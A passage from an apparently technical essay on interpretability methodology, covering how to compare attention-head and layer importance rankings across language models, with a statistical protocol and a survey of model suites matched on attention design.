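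Pairs of models that differ only in attention design would avoid this problem. The test then swaps the two labels within each pair, so the lowest possible p-value for n pairs is 2/2ⁿ. Five pairs can reach only about 0.06, while six can reach about 0.03.

### Different test sets for different models

Researchers often keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly. This is reasonable within one model, but it gives each model a different test set, and that alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose two heads, A and B, have exactly the same effects in a small model and a large one:

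| Head | Effect on easy prompts | Effect on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.4 |

There are 100 easy and 100 hard prompts. The small model solves 90 easy and 10 hard ones. The large model solves the same 100 prompts and another 80 hard ones. The average effects are then:

| Prompts kept | Effect of A | Effect of B | Top head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the small model solves | 0.92 | 0.50 | A |
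| Those the large model solves | 0.60 | 0.90 | B |

The top-ranked head differs between the two models even though each head behaves the same way in both. Keeping only the prompts that both models solve would rank A first in both. But those prompts are mostly easy, so the comparison would not show B's importance on hard ones. Reporting easy and hard prompts separately avoids both problems, as long as the researcher defines difficulty without using either model's results.

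The selection of facts could explain why Pythia-6.9B needed only 4 ablations on its own 357 facts in Venkatesh's study, but 93 on the 84 shared facts. After the 4 ablations, the model might still recall up to 71 of the 357 facts, and most of those could be shared facts.

But selection can't explain another of Venkatesh's results. Ablating layer 16 caused 100% damage on the model's own facts, while no single layer caused more than 30% damage on the shared facts. The 84 shared facts are a subset of the model's own 357, so a model that loses all 357 must also lose the shared ones. Either one of the figures is wrong or something else differed between the two conditions.

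### A protocol for comparing rankings

1. **Fix the task, the prompts and the kind of ablation.** *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) chose four candidate mechanisms, each with five wordings, before testing any model. Its five circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct still had only one head in common, in layer 25. Venkatesh's top five heads for IOI in the base version of that model were all in layer 0. The two studies used different procedures as well as different versions of the model. If procedures also vary in a comparison across models, the result will be just as hard to interpret.

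2. **Choose the correspondence before seeing any importance scores.** The rule should also specify what happens to components without a partner. If a researcher tries 20 independent rules on unrelated rankings, there is a 64% chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05.

3. **Refit the masks with several seeds and several draws of prompts.** These runs provide the reliabilities for the noise correction. If there are separately trained copies of a model, rank each of them too.

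4. **Validate the ranking in each model by ablation.** The same selection rule can work very differently across models. Wang ablated the five heads with the most induction-like attention in each of several models. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement that a model shows when a passage repeats. The selected set must also be small enough to leave heads for a control. Wang's induction community in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. No separate set has the same number of heads in each layer, and ablating the substitute controls removed 20% to 24% of the improvement.

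5. **Report heads and MLP blocks separately.** Each type needs its own reliability and its own level of agreement expected by chance.

6. **Test the result on models that played no part in developing it.** The researcher should predict the important components of a new model before ranking them, then ablate the predicted set, the model's own top-ranked set and a random control of the same size:

transfer = (drop from predicted set − drop from control) / (drop from own top set − drop from control)

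If these ablations lower accuracy by 26, 40 and 5 percentage points respectively, transfer is 21/35, or 0.6. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* used a similar safeguard for its rule about how heads respond to an intervention. It developed the rule on one family of tasks in four models, then tested it on IOI in GPT-2 small, using heads whose roles earlier studies had established. The rule predicted a response in ten late heads and none in ten earlier heads that the intervention couldn't reach, so the earlier heads served as a control.

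7. **Publish failures.** These include models in which the ranking failed validation and correspondences that left most components unmatched. If researchers publish only the successful comparisons, rankings will seem to transfer better than they do.

### Models that differ mainly in attention

One way to get a matched pair is to convert a trained multi-head model to grouped-query attention. Ainslie and colleagues average the key and value matrices of the heads that will share them, then briefly continue training. In *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2024) first transform the heads to make them more alike without changing what the model computes, then gradually prune the redundant parameters.

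Converting a model from multi-head to grouped-query attention largely solves the problem of matching heads between models, because each query head in the new model comes from a known head in the old one. But heads may change during the extra training, so the original model should get the same amount of extra training, as a control. The comparison tests the effect of converting heads that developed under multi-head attention, and heads in a model that had grouped-query attention from the start might be organised differently.

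Testing that requires training both designs from scratch. The closest match at a useful size is *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which compares eleven kinds of attention in models with 2.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same 98 billion tokens. The multi-head and grouped-query versions both have 24 layers with 24 query heads per layer, and their average scores on reasoning benchmarks are almost equal (57.8% and 57.9%).

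Even this pair differs in more than attention. Grouped-query attention needs fewer weights, so Liu and colleagues widened the MLP blocks from 8,192 to 9,728 units to keep the total size equal. Attention therefore accounts for about a fifth of each layer's weights in the grouped-query model and about a third in the other. If MLP blocks ranked higher in the grouped-query model, their greater width could be the reason. Keeping the width fixed would make that model smaller, so no such pair can match in every other respect.

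Liu and colleagues also trained a grouped-query version with 48 query heads per layer instead of 24. Comparing it with the standard version could help show how the number of heads affects a ranking, although its MLP blocks are also narrower. It is unclear whether all these models are public, because the model card, *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention (MLRA)* (2026), mentions only the weights for the new attention design.

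Two smaller suites do have public weights. *codemindv2* has 19 models with about 63 million parameters each. They include four pairs in which one model uses multi-head attention and the other uses grouped-query attention, and each pair has a different combination of position encoding and optimiser. Four pairs can't give a p-value below 0.125. Induction heads appeared in most Pythia models after about 2 billion training tokens, but the *codemindv2* models trained on only 1 billion, so the *codemindv2* models may not have learned the mechanisms researchers want to compare.

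The other suite is from *Nine attention variants, one Pareto plot*, in the newsletter efficientagent. Its nine models have about 30 million parameters and differ only in attention, but each was trained only once, on about 49 million tokens of simple stories. Sharing each key-value head between two query heads hardly increased the loss. The newsletter's explanation is that the heads were already doing similar work. Ablating heads singly and in pairs could test this, since removing redundant heads together should hurt performance much more than removing them separately.

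Some suites that look matched also differ in the number of heads. In *Memory Attention* (2026), the multi-head and grouped-query models have 16 query heads per layer, but the multi-query model has four, each four times as wide. *Memory Attention* warns that comparisons between its attention types also reflect these differences.

The best-matched suite for comparing transformers with designs that lack attention heads comes from *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025). It contains six Pythia-style transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models, each with 130 to 169 million parameters. All use the same tokenizer, and for each seed, the three designs were trained on the same text in the same order. Researchers could use these models to check whether layer rankings still differ between transformers and recurrent models when the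 training data is the same.

Existing models can help isolate a change in training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B with models chosen to differ from it as little as possible. Llama-3-8B has the same architecture but had less training on long texts and on languages other than English. Qwen3-8B, used to compare architectures, is a looser match because it has four more layers and narrower MLP blocks.

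No one seems to have published an importance ranking of the heads in any of these multi-head and grouped-query pairs, so the effect of attention design on rankings is still untested under controlled conditions. Some of the models needed for a small test already exist.

### Algorithms or components

One objection to comparing rankings across models is that researchers who want to explain how models solve a task may care more about whether the algorithm generalises. Pythia models of different sizes appear to solve IOI with the same steps, even though the heads that carry them out change during training.

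However, pruning, editing and monitoring act on particular components. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how researchers have compressed models and controlled their behaviour by intervening on selected heads. *HydraHead* (2026) uses causal tests of individual heads in a trained model to design a network that combines different kinds of attention. This kind of work requires knowing which heads carry out the algorithm, as well as the algorithm itself.

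This is a good reason to rank the components of the model that a researcher wants to change, but it doesn't show that the ranking has to transfer from another model. Methods such as Matryoshka attribution need little compute, so researchers can often compute a new ranking instead. Trott considers a similar argument, that automated methods could simply analyse every new model, and replies that researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble each other to make sense of the results.

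Transfer matters most when ranking the new model's components takes too much compute or when there are too few examples of the behaviour. The risk depends on how the transferred ranking is used. If it leads someone to prune the wrong head, a performance test can reveal the damage, but a monitor attached to the wrong head might never raise an alarm.
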